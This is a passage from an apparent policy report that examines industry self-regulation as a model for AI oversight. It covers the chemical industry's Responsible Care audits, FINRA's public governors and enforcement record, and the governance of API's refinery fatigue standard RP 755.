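The criteria are a bigger problem. A working group of the American Chemistry Council wrote the *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* (2019), and a council committee approved it. Nearly every clause uses the word "shall", but the specification requires a company only to have targets and lets it choose them. The company also decides what to measure, how to measure it and what counts as good performance. A plant with high emissions can pass if it sets goals, tracks them and has managers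 review the results.

Auditors inspect sites as well as read documents. Adhesives Mag reports that auditors at the chemical maker Momentive visited the headquarters and six plants, interviewed staff, watched work on the factory floor and checked compliance with regulations. But audits are required to cover only 30% of a member's American sites, including its headquarters, according to Kuraray's *Responsible Care and the American Chemistry Council*.

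According to the American Chemistry Council's *Illustrating Progress & Performance*, a company that fails to complete and pass its audits is subject to the council's governance process. It is unclear how serious a threat this is to members.

### Emissions and accidents after 2005

To find out whether the audits helped, researchers compared changes at members' and non-members' plants after 2005. If emissions fell by 20% in both groups, the estimated effect of the audits would be zero, because something else probably caused the fall.

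*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made this comparison for 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. The result held under different assumptions and after accounting for companies choosing whether to join. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar comparison at 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents.

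These studies don't prove that the audits had no effect. They cover only the first two rounds, and some companies may have started preparing soon after the 2002 vote, which would make the "before" years look better and the audits less useful. Auditors visit only some sites, so many plants counted as certified may never have been audited. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Still, nobody has shown that the audits reduced pollution or accidents, and the evidence so far supports the members who doubted in 2002 that audits would improve performance.

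### The industry's reply

Terry Yosie, the head of Responsible Care, told the student newspaper Duke Chronicle that the association was taking Lenox's findings seriously (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). He pointed to the new management system and to a mandatory security programme with outside verification, and added that a United Nations summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as a leading initiative. In 2006 Phillips reported that companies were generally positive about certification, which had helped them with staff turnover and control of suppliers, among other things. These are real benefits to a business, but they don't show that pollution fell.

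The American Chemistry Council now publishes performance figures. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that members have had 24% fewer of the most serious process failures, such as large leaks, since 2017, and that their employees' rate of recorded injuries and illnesses is down 26%. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants over a similar period.

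The improvements may well be real, but the council gives no figures for non-members. Members' emissions also fell in the 1990s, but more slowly than non-members' did. The council's figures also start in 2017, so they include no years before the audits for comparison.

### Outside auditors, but no outside governors

In *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, the American Chemistry Council writes "Don't just take our word for it" and offers the audits as the reason to believe its claims. The audits give outsiders some reason to believe that a certified company has the management system it claims to have, but much less reason to believe that it pollutes less than its competitors, because the criteria do not include that comparison.

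Auditors cannot change this because they have to apply the criteria they are given. The council's members can, but they have little incentive to. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by improving how the public sees them, without fixing the underlying problem. Neighbors could advise local plants through more than 230 community advisory panels in 2025, but that does not give them a vote on the standard.

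Giving unions or environmental groups seats on the council's committee might have produced a limit on emissions, or at least a public argument about why there wasn't one. It might also have achieved very little, because the companies could have outvoted them and, since membership is voluntary, the dirtiest could have left if the standard became too strict. King and Lenox thought a programme like this probably needs penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders, such as the federal regulator that backs INPO.

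The government supplied the information, though not the penalties. Federal law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to Responsible Care, which is how researchers discovered that members were lagging. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

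## Wall Street's self-regulator and its public board members

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, is the model for the body that the leading AI companies are planning. It is a self-regulatory organisation, which means that the industry pays for it and it makes and enforces rules for its members under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It differs from the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in that brokers have to join and people from outside the industry hold half the seats on its board.

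### How FINRA polices brokers

Firms must register with FINRA before doing securities business with the investing public. In April 2026 it had 156 large members, 2,847 small ones and some mid-size ones, according to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026). FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC must approve them and can add to them or delete them at any time.

FINRA's own staff routinely examine each firm every one, two or four years, depending on how risky FINRA thinks the firm is, and they may carry out an extra examination after a complaint or a tip. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) puts the yearly totals at more than 2,100 routine examinations and about 5,000 extra ones. Unlike a chemical company, a broker cannot hire a different examiner if it finds the current one too strict.

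According to its *Key Statistics*, FINRA filed 730 disciplinary actions in 2024, ordered firms and individuals to give up $75.6 million in fines and improper profits, barred 182 people from the industry and expelled four firms. FINRA keeps the fines and publishes an account of how it uses them. Its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists $10.4 million for better examination tools.

### The missing eighths

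FINRA dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The NASD had policed brokers since 1939. From 1971 it also owned the Nasdaq stock market, so it was regulating a business it wanted to succeed. Its by-laws gave investors and listed companies some seats on the board but guaranteed the brokers a majority.

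Investors on Nasdaq traded with dealers known as market makers. A dealer posts two prices for a stock, a lower one at which it will buy and a higher one at which it will sell, and tries to earn the difference. Investors care about the gap between the highest price at which any dealer will buy and the lowest price at which any dealer will sell, because they would lose that amount on each share if they bought it and immediately sold it. Competition between dealers should keep the gap small.

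Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but the dealers quoted most stocks worth more than $10 only in even eighths. A price might go from $20¼ to $20½, but hardly ever to $20⅜, so the gap could not fall below a quarter of a dollar. Buying and selling 1,000 shares therefore cost an investor at least $250, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed the missing eighths and suggested in 1994 that the dealers were implicitly colluding. Newspapers reported on their study, investors sued, and the Justice Department and the SEC began investigations. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case against Alex. Brown & Sons and other dealers, although it found no evidence that all the dealers had ever met and agreed on anything.

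The SEC's August report (SEC, 1996) explained how the dealers had managed without an agreement. Its staff had reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines. Senior traders taught junior ones that dealers whose buying and selling prices were 75 cents or more apart should quote only in even eighths. Anyone who broke the rule could expect hostile phone calls, and other dealers sometimes refused to trade with them. One trader said the calls had worked on him early in his career because he "wanted to be accepted."

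Prices can bunch at round numbers for innocent reasons, but the SEC had good evidence that this did not explain the dealers' public prices. The same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks on Instinet, a private, anonymous trading system that did not affect the prices they had to give the public.

### What the NASD did with the warnings

The NASD had known about the practice for years. In June 1990 its trading committee, made up largely of dealers, discussed it, and one member called it an "ethic". The committee decided to leave the matter to a trade association. Two years later a senior NASD executive wrote a memo that described the pressure on dealers who narrowed the gap and recommended protecting them. The top managers received the memo but did not investigate.

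After the Christie and Schultz study, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the finding. It sometimes ran preliminary studies to see the likely answer before hiring an outside economist. One of its research contracts let it block publication for $1,000, and the reason given in an internal memo was that poor results might bring bad publicity.

The dealers also had strong influence over discipline. NASD staff needed permission from a committee of members before they could bring a case, and members then judged it. Managers asked firms to rate individual examiners. The NASD put much more effort into pursuing small firms that used its automatic system for small orders, which the dealers disliked, than into pursuing dealers who refused to honor their posted prices or reported trades late. Some of those small firms may well have broken the rules, but many dealers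 had too.

INPO at least confronted the managers at Peach Bottom. The NASD never opened an inquiry, although it already had SEC oversight and the power to discipline its members.

### Outsiders get a majority

In November 1994, soon after the SEC opened its formal inquiry, the NASD's board asked a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman to review how the organisation was run. The committee recommended separating the regulator from the stock market and giving the public at least half the seats on each board. The NASD made most of these changes in early 1996. Non-industry members got a majority on the main board and half the seats on the boards of two new subsidiaries, one for regulation and one for Nasdaq.

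The SEC wanted more. In August 1996 it censured the NASD, which agreed to a long list of changes without admitting or denying the findings. NASD staff would no longer need a members' committee to approve a case. Professional hearing officers would preside over disciplinary hearings, though industry people would still make up most of each panel. The NASD also promised to record every order from arrival to execution, and to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. Separately, the SEC was working on rules to make dealers show the public their best prices.

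With so many changes in one year, nobody can credit later improvements to the new directors alone. And some of the improvement came before them. The SEC counted the NASD's formal cases against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, which included the larger ones:

| Year | Failing to honor a posted price | Late or faulty trade reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 2 | 9 |
| 1992 | 2 | 6 |
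| 1993 | 0 | 4 |
| 1994 | 2 | 3 |
| 1995 | 13 | 16 |

Enforcement picked up in 1995, when brokers still controlled the board. By the SEC's account, the NASD made these cases a priority after learning that the SEC was worried about them. Some dealers had started using odd eighths in well-known stocks earlier, in late May 1994, after the bad publicity and a meeting at which an NASD executive urged them to narrow their spreads. Publicity and government pressure therefore came before the public directors.

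### Who counts as public?

FINRA now has 22 governors: 11 public, 10 from the industry and its chief executive. The public governors outnumber the industry's but are not a majority, so if the chief executive sided with the industry, the vote would be tied at 11 to 11. The by-laws allow up to 25 governors, with any extra seats going to the public, and in 2017 the board had 24 governors, 13 of them public. The current chair, Scott Curtis, is an industry governor and the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James.

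A public governor cannot have a "material business relationship" with a broker, but many come from finance. Current public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and three former securities regulators. Another works for people whose savings are at stake, as the top lawyer at the pension fund for Texas teachers. FINRA's list includes nobody from a union or a consumer group.

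FINRA's *Article I Definitions* classifies people who have worked for a broker as industry governors only if they did so within the past year. A former executive may therefore qualify for a public seat soon after leaving the industry. The board appoints the public governors from candidates its nominating committee puts forward, so no outside group chooses them.

PIABA's *FINRA Governance Review* argued in 2017 that the industry kept substantial control despite the public seats. PIABA is an association of lawyers who represent investors, often against brokers, and has its own quarrel with FINRA. But it did make a specific complaint in a press release, objecting that FINRA had "simply relabeled" one governor as public (PIABA, 2017). *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), mentions continuing concern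 about "composition drift", in which new conflicts of interest among public members gradually pull a board away from the public's priorities.

Industry knowledge is useful in a public board member. A retired technology chief from Morgan Stanley probably understands how trading systems fail better than a consumer advocate would, and public members without such knowledge may simply defer to the industry governors. But pension funds and consumer groups could also nominate people with the right experience, so the board's own committee doesn't have to select every candidate.

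### Stanford and Madoff

Two enormous frauds tested the reformed regulator. Allen Stanford sold investors what he called certificates of deposit from an offshore bank. Between 2003 and 2005, the NASD received credible warnings about them from at least five sources. In a five-page letter sent in July 2005, the SEC's Fort Worth office explained why the bank's supposed investments could not have earned such steady high returns.

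The NASD's Dallas staff cut their inquiry short because they were unsure whether an offshore certificate of deposit was legally a security. They fined Stanford's firm $10,000 over its advertising. The SEC staff's letter did not reach senior managers in Washington until December 2008. Customers held about $1.5 billion of the certificates in October 2004 and about $7.2 billion by the time the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009. The SEC was also slow, since its staff had written the letter three and a half years earlier.

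Bernard Madoff was harder to catch. The NASD and then FINRA examined his brokerage at least every other year for two decades, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. He also ran a fraudulent investment business that cost its clients an estimated $64 billion. He kept that business on a separate floor with separate bank accounts and did not mention it to FINRA, which had no authority over investment advisers anyway.

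Still, FINRA's examiners had chances to catch the fraud. They saw that Madoff's firm made large, regular payments to a related company that was bringing him investors, but they did not look into why. In 2006 the SEC made Madoff's firm register as an investment adviser. The registration went into a database that FINRA ran for the SEC, but FINRA's own examiners had no direct access to those entries. They relied almost entirely on what firms told them. The SEC's examiners made the same mistake. The SEC (2009) reviewed their work and found that they had not checked Madoff's trades against an independent source, and would probably have found the fraud if they had.

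It is hard to blame the public governors for much of this, because the warnings about Stanford stopped in a regional office and no one at FINRA ever saw all of them together. But this also means public seats on the board do little to improve an examination if warnings don't reach it.

The public governors did their best work after the frauds. In April 2009 the board set up a committee of four public governors, advised by three industry governors, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's lawyers reviewed the files and conducted 60 interviews with staff. The four governors, Bowsher and colleagues, described the missed warnings in detail and told FINRA to create a fraud unit, give examiners everything it knew about a firm, and check firms' figures with banks and auditors.

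FINRA published all this, which is a big improvement on the NASD's denials in 1994 and more than INPO has made public about its work at Davis-Besse. This doesn't prove that public governors made the difference, because an industry board facing the same disgrace might have ordered a similar inquiry, as the NASD's board did in 1994. The committee was also not entirely disinterested, since it wanted Congress to give FINRA power over investment advisers. That power might have helped with Madoff, but it would also have made FINRA more important.

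### Fewer expulsions

Enforcement has since fallen sharply. From 2004 to 2008, FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms and barred 433 people a year. From 2020 to 2024, FINRA expelled 19 firms in total, fewer than four a year, and barred about 220 people a year. The number of member firms has also dropped since 2008, but by less than 40%.

FINRA took 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from the year before, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million. Restitution, the money firms must pay back to customers, fell 35% to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

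Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may have become gentler with them. Penalty counts can't show which, because they leave out violations that nobody caught or punished. They also don't show what the public governors contributed, since outsiders sat on the board in both periods. To isolate their effect, researchers would need to compare self-regulators that differ mainly in who governs them, or have a record of how public and industry governors voted on the same questions.

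### Alpine Securities and the source of FINRA's power

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has argued in court since October 2022 that FINRA is unconstitutional. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that in March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered the firm to stop and to pay back more than $2.3 million. A year later, FINRA decided that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times and tried to expel it through a fast-track procedure.

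In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped the expulsion. All three judges agreed that FINRA could not expel Alpine in this way before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but they split two to one on FINRA's wider authority, as Sidley Austin's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. FINRA changed its rules to match the ruling. In June the Supreme Court (2025) declined to hear Alpine's petition.

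The constitutional questions then went back to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the case on 23 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). One claim, that firms facing penalties have a right to a jury, would have to go directly to an appeals court. Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal.

Howell held that FINRA is a private body, so the president has no say over its officers, and that Congress may rely on it because the SEC has the last word. In her view, the SEC makes the actual decision to exclude a broker from the market and FINRA only recommends it, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet* describes another case, *Kim v. FINRA*, in which a federal court gave weight to the fact that public officials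 do not appoint FINRA's board. So although FINRA's "public" governors come from outside the industry, they are not accountable to the public.

| | At FINRA | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | FINRA | The board's votes and the SEC's approval |
| Who picks the assessor? | FINRA, which uses its own staff | Compulsory membership |
| Who pays? | All members, through fees | Compulsory membership |
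| What access? | Site visits and firms' records, with little outside checking in 2009 | FINRA's rules, within limits set by Congress |
| Who controls publication? | FINRA, which publishes its disciplinary cases | FINRA's rules |
| What follows a bad finding? | Fines, bars and expulsion | The law, with appeals to the SEC and then the courts |

Lawyers for both brokers and investors have questioned how closely the SEC uses its powers over FINRA. Dochtor Kennedy, who has represented brokers in other challenges to FINRA, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it depends on a record that FINRA has compiled. PIABA, whose members represent investors, complained in 2017 that the SEC hardly oversaw FINRA. The two groups rarely agree, so their shared criticism deserves some weight.

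Brokers can't ignore FINRA because membership is compulsory and the SEC backs it, and this would be true even if every governor worked for a brokerage. But neither ensures that FINRA will act against its most powerful members. The public governors are meant to do that, and the 2009 review is the clearest sign that they sometimes help.

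## The refinery fatigue standard and the union that walked out

FINRA gives outsiders seats on its board. An industry body can also give outsiders seats on the committee that writes its rules, where they can vote on them. The American oil industry tried this after an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers there were restarting a unit after maintenance when a tower overfilled. Flammable liquid escaped and ignited, and the explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured 180.

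The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that fatigue was one of many causes. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts during the maintenance shutdown, some for 29 days in a row. The CSB concluded that they were probably too tired to realize the tower was overfilling and to act quickly. Neither the federal workplace safety regulator nor API, the oil industry's trade association, had guidelines limiting such hours.

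BP also judged its safety mostly by everyday injuries such as slips and falls, as other refiners did, although these are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Gary Beevers, a vice-president of the United Steelworkers union (USW), pointed out in Occupational Health & Safety's *Steelworkers, API Part Ways on Refinery Fatigue Standard* that Texas City's injury rate was low in 2005.

In March 2007 the CSB recommended that API and the USW write two standards together. Recommended Practice (RP) 755 was to limit hours and days of work. RP 754 was to define better safety indicators, including counts of failures such as leaks and earlier warning signs such as overdue inspections. Some of these figures were to be public nationwide. Both committees had to follow ANSI's rules, but the CSB went beyond ANSI's requirements by also asking for members from government, public-interest and environmental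 groups, along with scientific experts.

The CSB later collected public comments on the fatigue standard from ACOEM (2013), a college of occupational physicians, and from API, ANSI, the union, federal safety experts and refinery workers. One commenter, Thomas Raslear of the Federal Railroad Administration, gave a practical reason for involving the union. A fatigue programme is unlikely to work if the workers had no part in designing it, because managers have to schedule enough time for sleep and workers have to turn up rested. The companies also had a conflict of interest, because shorter hours usually mean hiring more people.

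### API's invitations and the union's exit

In its comment to the CSB, API described how it recruited committee members. It advertised the fatigue project in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, in March 2008, and ANSI announced it in a newsletter in April, but nobody volunteered. In May API wrote directly to a list of organisations and individuals, offering them a vote, or observer status if they only wanted to comment. The committee first met in Houston in July 2008 and went on to hold nine meetings in person. It heard from transport and nuclear experts, and from a sleep researcher the union had requested.

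In early August 2009 the union left both committees. *USW withdraws from refinery safety talks with API* (Dittrick, 2009) reported that Beevers objected to a process in which 22 oil companies had one vote each and the unions had three votes in all. Beevers also said that API had excluded environmental and public-interest groups, that the companies had fought the union over how much to tell the public about safety failures, and that they would not commit to reducing overtime.

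API accused the union of using the committee to pursue its national bargaining strategy. API's main example was that the union wanted the standard to include a numerical target for reducing open shifts, which are vacancies that managers know about at least a week ahead and have to fill with overtime. According to API's statement in Occupational Health & Safety, most of the committee liked the idea of targets but wanted each site to set its own.

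"Excluded" is too strong, because API issued invitations and added people the union suggested if they were willing to serve. The union had a bargaining interest in staffing and overtime, but this doesn't make staffing irrelevant to fatigue. Circadian, the consultancy API had hired to write the standard's technical guide, called a mismatch between workload and staffing one of the most important causes of fatigue in a later white paper, which the union quoted in its comment.

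IndustriALL's *Steelworkers Say US Oil Industry Tainting Safety-Practice Standards* (2009) reports that the union planned to survey its members and use the results in a campaign aimed at the CSB. Meanwhile, API released the draft for public comment in October 2009, and the committee voted without the union. ANSI approved RP 755 in April 2010.

The union sent no comments on the draft and did not appeal. This was a missed chance, because ANSI tests for dominance only if someone complains. In 2013 ANSI reported that nobody had ever challenged RP 755, so the union never found out whether ANSI would have agreed with it.

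### Fifteen votes out of 22

Under API's current *Procedures for Standards Development* (2025), each company has one vote, and ballots follow ANSI's sample two-thirds rule. The 2009 edition may have differed.

The CSB counted one to three union members on the fatigue committee in its early stages, about 15 to 20 members from industry, and fewer than five others. Even in the mix most favorable to the union, with 3 union members, 15 from industry and 4 others, industry has 15 of the 22 votes (68%), exactly the number needed to pass a draft by a two-thirds majority.

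| How the 22 members vote | Yes | No | Share voting yes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry yes, everyone else no | 15 | 7 | 68.2% | Passes |
| The same, but one industry member abstains | 14 | 7 | 66.7% | Passes |
| The same, but two industry members abstain | 13 | 7 | 65.0% | Fails |
| One industry member votes no | 14 | 8 | 63.6% | Fails |
| One of the four others sides with industry | 16 | 6 | 72.7% | Passes |

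Even in the best case, then, the union and all four others are one vote short of a blocking share. The union could not count on all four, because one was Circadian, which was working for API. At the other end of the CSB's ranges, with 20 industry members, 1 from the union and 4 others, industry has 80% of the votes.

The union had left before the formal ballot, so these votes are hypothetical. But the committee also voted during drafting. Kim Nibarger, a safety specialist, wrote in the union's comment that API moved quickly to votes instead of working through disagreements, and that the industry majority consistently won.

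The interviewee in World Oil's *The standards development process, part 3* (2024) says that consensus in API's process requires broad support from every category of member. The ballot rule doesn't guarantee this, because it counts all the votes together. If 15 companies agree and every union member objects, the draft still passes.

ANSI's balance rule is supposed to prevent this. Its one-third limit would have allowed industry 7 of the 22 seats. To keep all 15 industry members within that limit, API would have needed 30 members from outside the industry, but it had about 7.

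### One industry or four?

API could meet the one-third criterion more easily if it divided the industry into several categories. Its list of invitees had eight categories, four of them mainly business: refiners, chemical companies, engineering and construction firms, and associations. Fifteen industry members split into groups of, say, 6, 4, 3 and 2 would satisfy the criterion because no group has more than 7.

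There can be good reasons for such a split. A refiner and the contractor that installed a faulty valve may be opponents in a dispute over it. But their interests are much closer on working hours, since both employ people on long shifts and would have to pay for more staff. The CSB's staff therefore treated them as one bloc. ANSI's ban on inventing categories to avoid balance is hard to enforce, because it is hard to prove why someone created a category. Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021) found in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways.

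API has since tightened its rules in two ways that would have affected this committee. In 2025 it abolished "association" as an interest category, so a refiners' trade association should now normally count as a refiner. It also took away the vote of any consultant it pays to work on a standard. Under that rule, Circadian would have had no vote on RP 755. A union branch in Lemont, Illinois, had complained about Circadian's vote because the firm also sells help with moving to 12-hour shifts.

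### What the 2010 standard required

RP 755 called for companies to run a fatigue risk management system, a set of policies for spotting and reducing tiredness at work. Most of the standard was optional. The CSB's 2013 critique lists provisions that used "should" where CSB staff thought an effective standard needed "shall", including written fatigue policies, a named responsible manager, assessments of how many workers each job needs, and consideration of fatigue in accident investigations.

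API replied that 62% of these statements in RP 755 were "should" and 38% were "shall", almost the same as in RP 754, which the CSB had treated much more kindly. But it also matters which provisions are optional. The mandatory limits allowed long hours, which the standard justified by assuming that the company had a good fatigue system. That system was mostly optional, so a company could use the long hours without most of the protections that were supposed to make them safe. The National Transportation Safety Board raised the same concern.

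In normal operation an employee could work seven 12-hour shifts in a row, or 84 hours in a week. During an outage, when a unit is down for maintenance, the limit rose to 14 shifts in a row, followed by at least 36 hours off. Someone on day shifts gets 36 hours off by missing one shift, so an operator could work 28 days out of 29, compared with the 29 in a row that some operators at Texas City had worked.

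The nuclear work-hour rules that the CSB cites are much tighter:

| | RP 755 (2010) | Nuclear rules |
|---|---|---|
| Most hours in 7 days, on 12-hour shifts | 84 | 72 |
| Most 12-hour shifts for an operator in 15 days of an outage | 14 | 12 |
| Time off for an operator during an outage | At least 36 hours after a run of shifts | At least 3 days in every 15 |

The nuclear rules allow exceptions in emergencies, and RP 755 also had some safeguards. Companies had to design their fatigue systems so that people did not often work near the limits, and an employee could ask for 48 hours off instead of 36. Still, the standard relaxed its limits at the most dangerous time. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, which the CSB quotes, 60 to 75% of major accidents in continuous processes happen outside routine operation, such as during startup and shutdown.

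RP 755 also relied heavily on people noticing their own fatigue. Employees had to tell a supervisor if they were too tired to work safely, but the standard did not explain what the supervisor should then do. The CSB objected that tired people are bad at judging how tired they are, and Circadian's technical guide made the same point.

### The case for flexibility

API's best argument was that limits on hours may not reduce fatigue, or can replace one danger with another. It cited a study of 2,323 medical interns before and after a 2011 cut in their permitted hours. The interns worked less but did not sleep more, and they reported more medical errors. API also described a proposal to fly North Sea oil workers home every week instead of every two or three. It said the risk of death was 83 times as high on the helicopter flight as at work on the rig.

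ACOEM also favored a full fatigue system over relying on hours limits, and rejected the CSB's complaint that RP 755 put too much weight on training and self-awareness. This is a good argument for having a fatigue system and a reason to make one compulsory, but it does less to justify 14 shifts in a row. Offshore workers live on the rig, while RP 755 covers daily commuters. API argued that refinery workers put the rest of their lives on hold during an outage, but the technical guide conceded that no peer-reviewed study had examined 14 consecutive 12-hour shifts among commuters.

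API also quoted the National Sleep Foundation's praise for the draft. But in a 2013 comment, the foundation called the limits excessive and wanted companies to be required to adopt a fatigue system.

### What three votes won

The union got more out of the committee than its share of the votes would suggest. In an appendix to API's comment, API lists wording that the union had influenced and that stayed in after it left:

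- Companies had to consult "key stakeholders" on how to apply the standard locally.
- They should encourage workers to admit fatigue without fear of reprisal.
- They should offer programmes for sleep disorders, instead of imposing them.
- The standard warned that nobody could keep working at the hours limits for long.

API compiled the list to defend itself, but the union did influence these passages. Most of them cost a company little. The union lost on open shifts, where meeting its demand would have required hiring.

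Employees also disagreed among themselves. The union's national representative wanted at least 48 hours off after a run of shifts, but its other representatives, like most of the industry, preferred 36. Some employees oppose limits altogether. An operator at a Suncor plant told the CSB that many colleagues depend on overtime pay and resist anything that might reduce it, and that some work up to 1,000 extra hours a year. A union seat gives a voice to people who know the work and bear much of the risk, but they don't always want the strictest safety limits.

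In 2012 the union accepted RP 755 as the starting point for negotiations with refiners. In the union's later account of those talks, Nibarger wrote that most companies proposed schedules at the top of the permitted range, and that some said they didn't have to follow a recommended practice at all. David Handkins, an operator at CITGO's Lemont refinery, reported that the company intended to deal only with the "shalls", the standard's mandatory provisions. He also said that managers had stopped paying overtime for an extra operator during busy maintenance periods, citing fatigue, and that the regular crew had to absorb the work. Handkins and Nibarger were on the same side of a labour dispute, so their accounts need some caution, but one would expect a company trying to save money to drop everything optional.

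RP 755 is a set of criteria, and in 2010 it left the checking to the companies:

| | Under the 2010 edition of RP 755 |
|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria? | A committee on which industry could carry a ballot alone |
| Who picks the assessor? | Nobody; the company reviews its own system, and even that is a "should" |
| Who pays? | The company |
| What access? | None for outside assessors |
| Who controls publication? | The company |
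| What follows a bad finding? | No penalty under the standard, though a union can raise the matter in bargaining |

### The second edition

Before the CSB's staff published their critique in March 2013, employers had argued that it was too early to judge the standard, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CSB Sharply Criticizes API 755 and Seeks Public Comment*. The staff recommended the status "Open—Unacceptable Action". The CSB has no power to fine API or rewrite the standard, so the damage would have been to API's reputation.

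API published a second edition in May 2019. The union took part in the committee meetings this time, along with members from government, industry, consultancies and professional societies. CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2021) lists the main changes:

- Several "should" statements became "shall".
- The process for approving exceptions became stricter where the risk of fatigue was greatest.
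- Companies got guidance on calling people in to work at short notice.
- The standard now referred to objective, validated tools for assessing a person's fatigue.
- The limits on hours became simpler, "with increased flexibility and clarity".
- There was more information on the work environment.

The board then closed the recommendation as acceptable in January 2021, almost 14 years after making it.

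Several of these changes are clear improvements. The limits on hours are harder to judge, because greater flexibility can mean longer hours and the CSB's summary doesn't give the new figures. Seba, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the revision was meant to tighten the limits. The summary also doesn't mention a target for open shifts. Companies could still decide whether and how to apply the standard.

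### Did the union's return make the difference?

The standard was weak after the union left and improved after it came back, but this doesn't show that the union's seat caused the improvement. The CSB publicly criticized the standard between the two editions and asked for much the same things as the union. The CSB, Raslear and the union all wanted more "shalls". The CSB and Raslear also wanted something better than self-assessment, and the union complained that a company could escape the limits by filling in an exception form. If API had only wanted to satisfy the CSB, it would probably have made several of the same changes without the union's participation.

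API's standards may also become stricter as they age. In 2013 API told the CSB that this often happens as companies gain experience, and cited a pressure relief standard that had gained 130 "shall" statements in revision. RP 754 also became stricter, even though environmental and civic groups had never joined the committee. The third edition, in 2021, required companies to weight accidents by severity, which had been optional.

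The walkout may have achieved more than the union's three votes could have. The first criticism in the CSB's 2013 evaluation was that the committee lacked balance and labour had left it. By leaving, the union made it much harder for API to present RP 755 as the joint standard the CSB had asked for. This worked only because a public agency had named the union as a partner; otherwise, API could have published the standard and ignored the union's absence.

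The committee's records could settle some of this. API's current procedures require a register of the comments on each ballot and what the committee did about them. If the register for the second edition shows that the union proposed the stricter exception process and the companies resisted it, the union's seat mattered. If the companies' own first draft already included the change, outside pressure or experience explains it better.

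### Why environmental groups never came

For RP 754, the CSB accepted that API had sought a wide range of members. But the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) found that the committee included none of the community leaders, regulators, environmental groups or scientific experts the board had wanted. The only explanation the CSB gave for their absence was that membership is voluntary. It closed the recommendation as an "Acceptable Alternative Action", in effect accepting the standard without the committee it had asked for.

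Time and money are probably a large part of the reason. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023) records that the RP 754 committee held 11 meetings and calls over about two years, and that the union joined 10 of them before it left. The fatigue committee's nine meetings were all in person. If each took two days with travel and another two to prepare, one member would have spent 36 working days on one standard. A refinery's safety engineer can do this as part of the job, but a small charity would have to give up other work. ANSI bans undue financial barriers, but the ban doesn't cover the salaries of people who take part.

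The technical subject matter is another obstacle. Someone arguing over what size of leak a refinery should report needs to know a lot about refineries, and most people with that knowledge work for the industry. API's procedures require members to be able to contribute technical knowledge, though API may not use this requirement to restrict membership unreasonably. No environmental group joined the fatigue committee, perhaps because shift patterns are far from most groups' concerns. That explanation is weaker for RP 754, which covers the leaks and fires that a refinery's neighbors worry about.

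Outsiders may also doubt that anyone will listen. Max Kieba, an engineer at the federal pipeline safety agency, wrote in his comment to the CSB that the agency had sent suggestions on the draft fatigue standard in late 2009 and received no reply. He added that committees that properly follow the ANSI process usually answer even non-members. Outsiders also have little say over which standards API takes on, because the policy committees that approve new projects are open only to its member companies.

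Finally, a group that expects to lose every vote has little reason to join. In the example of 22 members, if Circadian sides with industry, the vote is 16 to 6. If one or two environmental groups join and vote no, the draft still passes, because 16 to 8 is exactly two-thirds. A third makes the vote 16 to 9, or 64%, and the draft fails.

So each group could rightly think its own vote made no difference, but three together could have blocked the standard. API sent notices and letters, and left each organisation to decide for itself. The CSB could have asked several groups to commit jointly to taking part, ideally with money for their travel and time. API might have responded by recruiting more companies, unless someone enforced the one-third limit.

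## Two factory safety programmes in Bangladesh, one with unions on the board

On the American refinery committee, labour had seats but few votes. After 2013, two programmes inspected garment factories in Bangladesh. The Accord gave unions as many votes as the companies, while the Alliance gave them no seats on its board.

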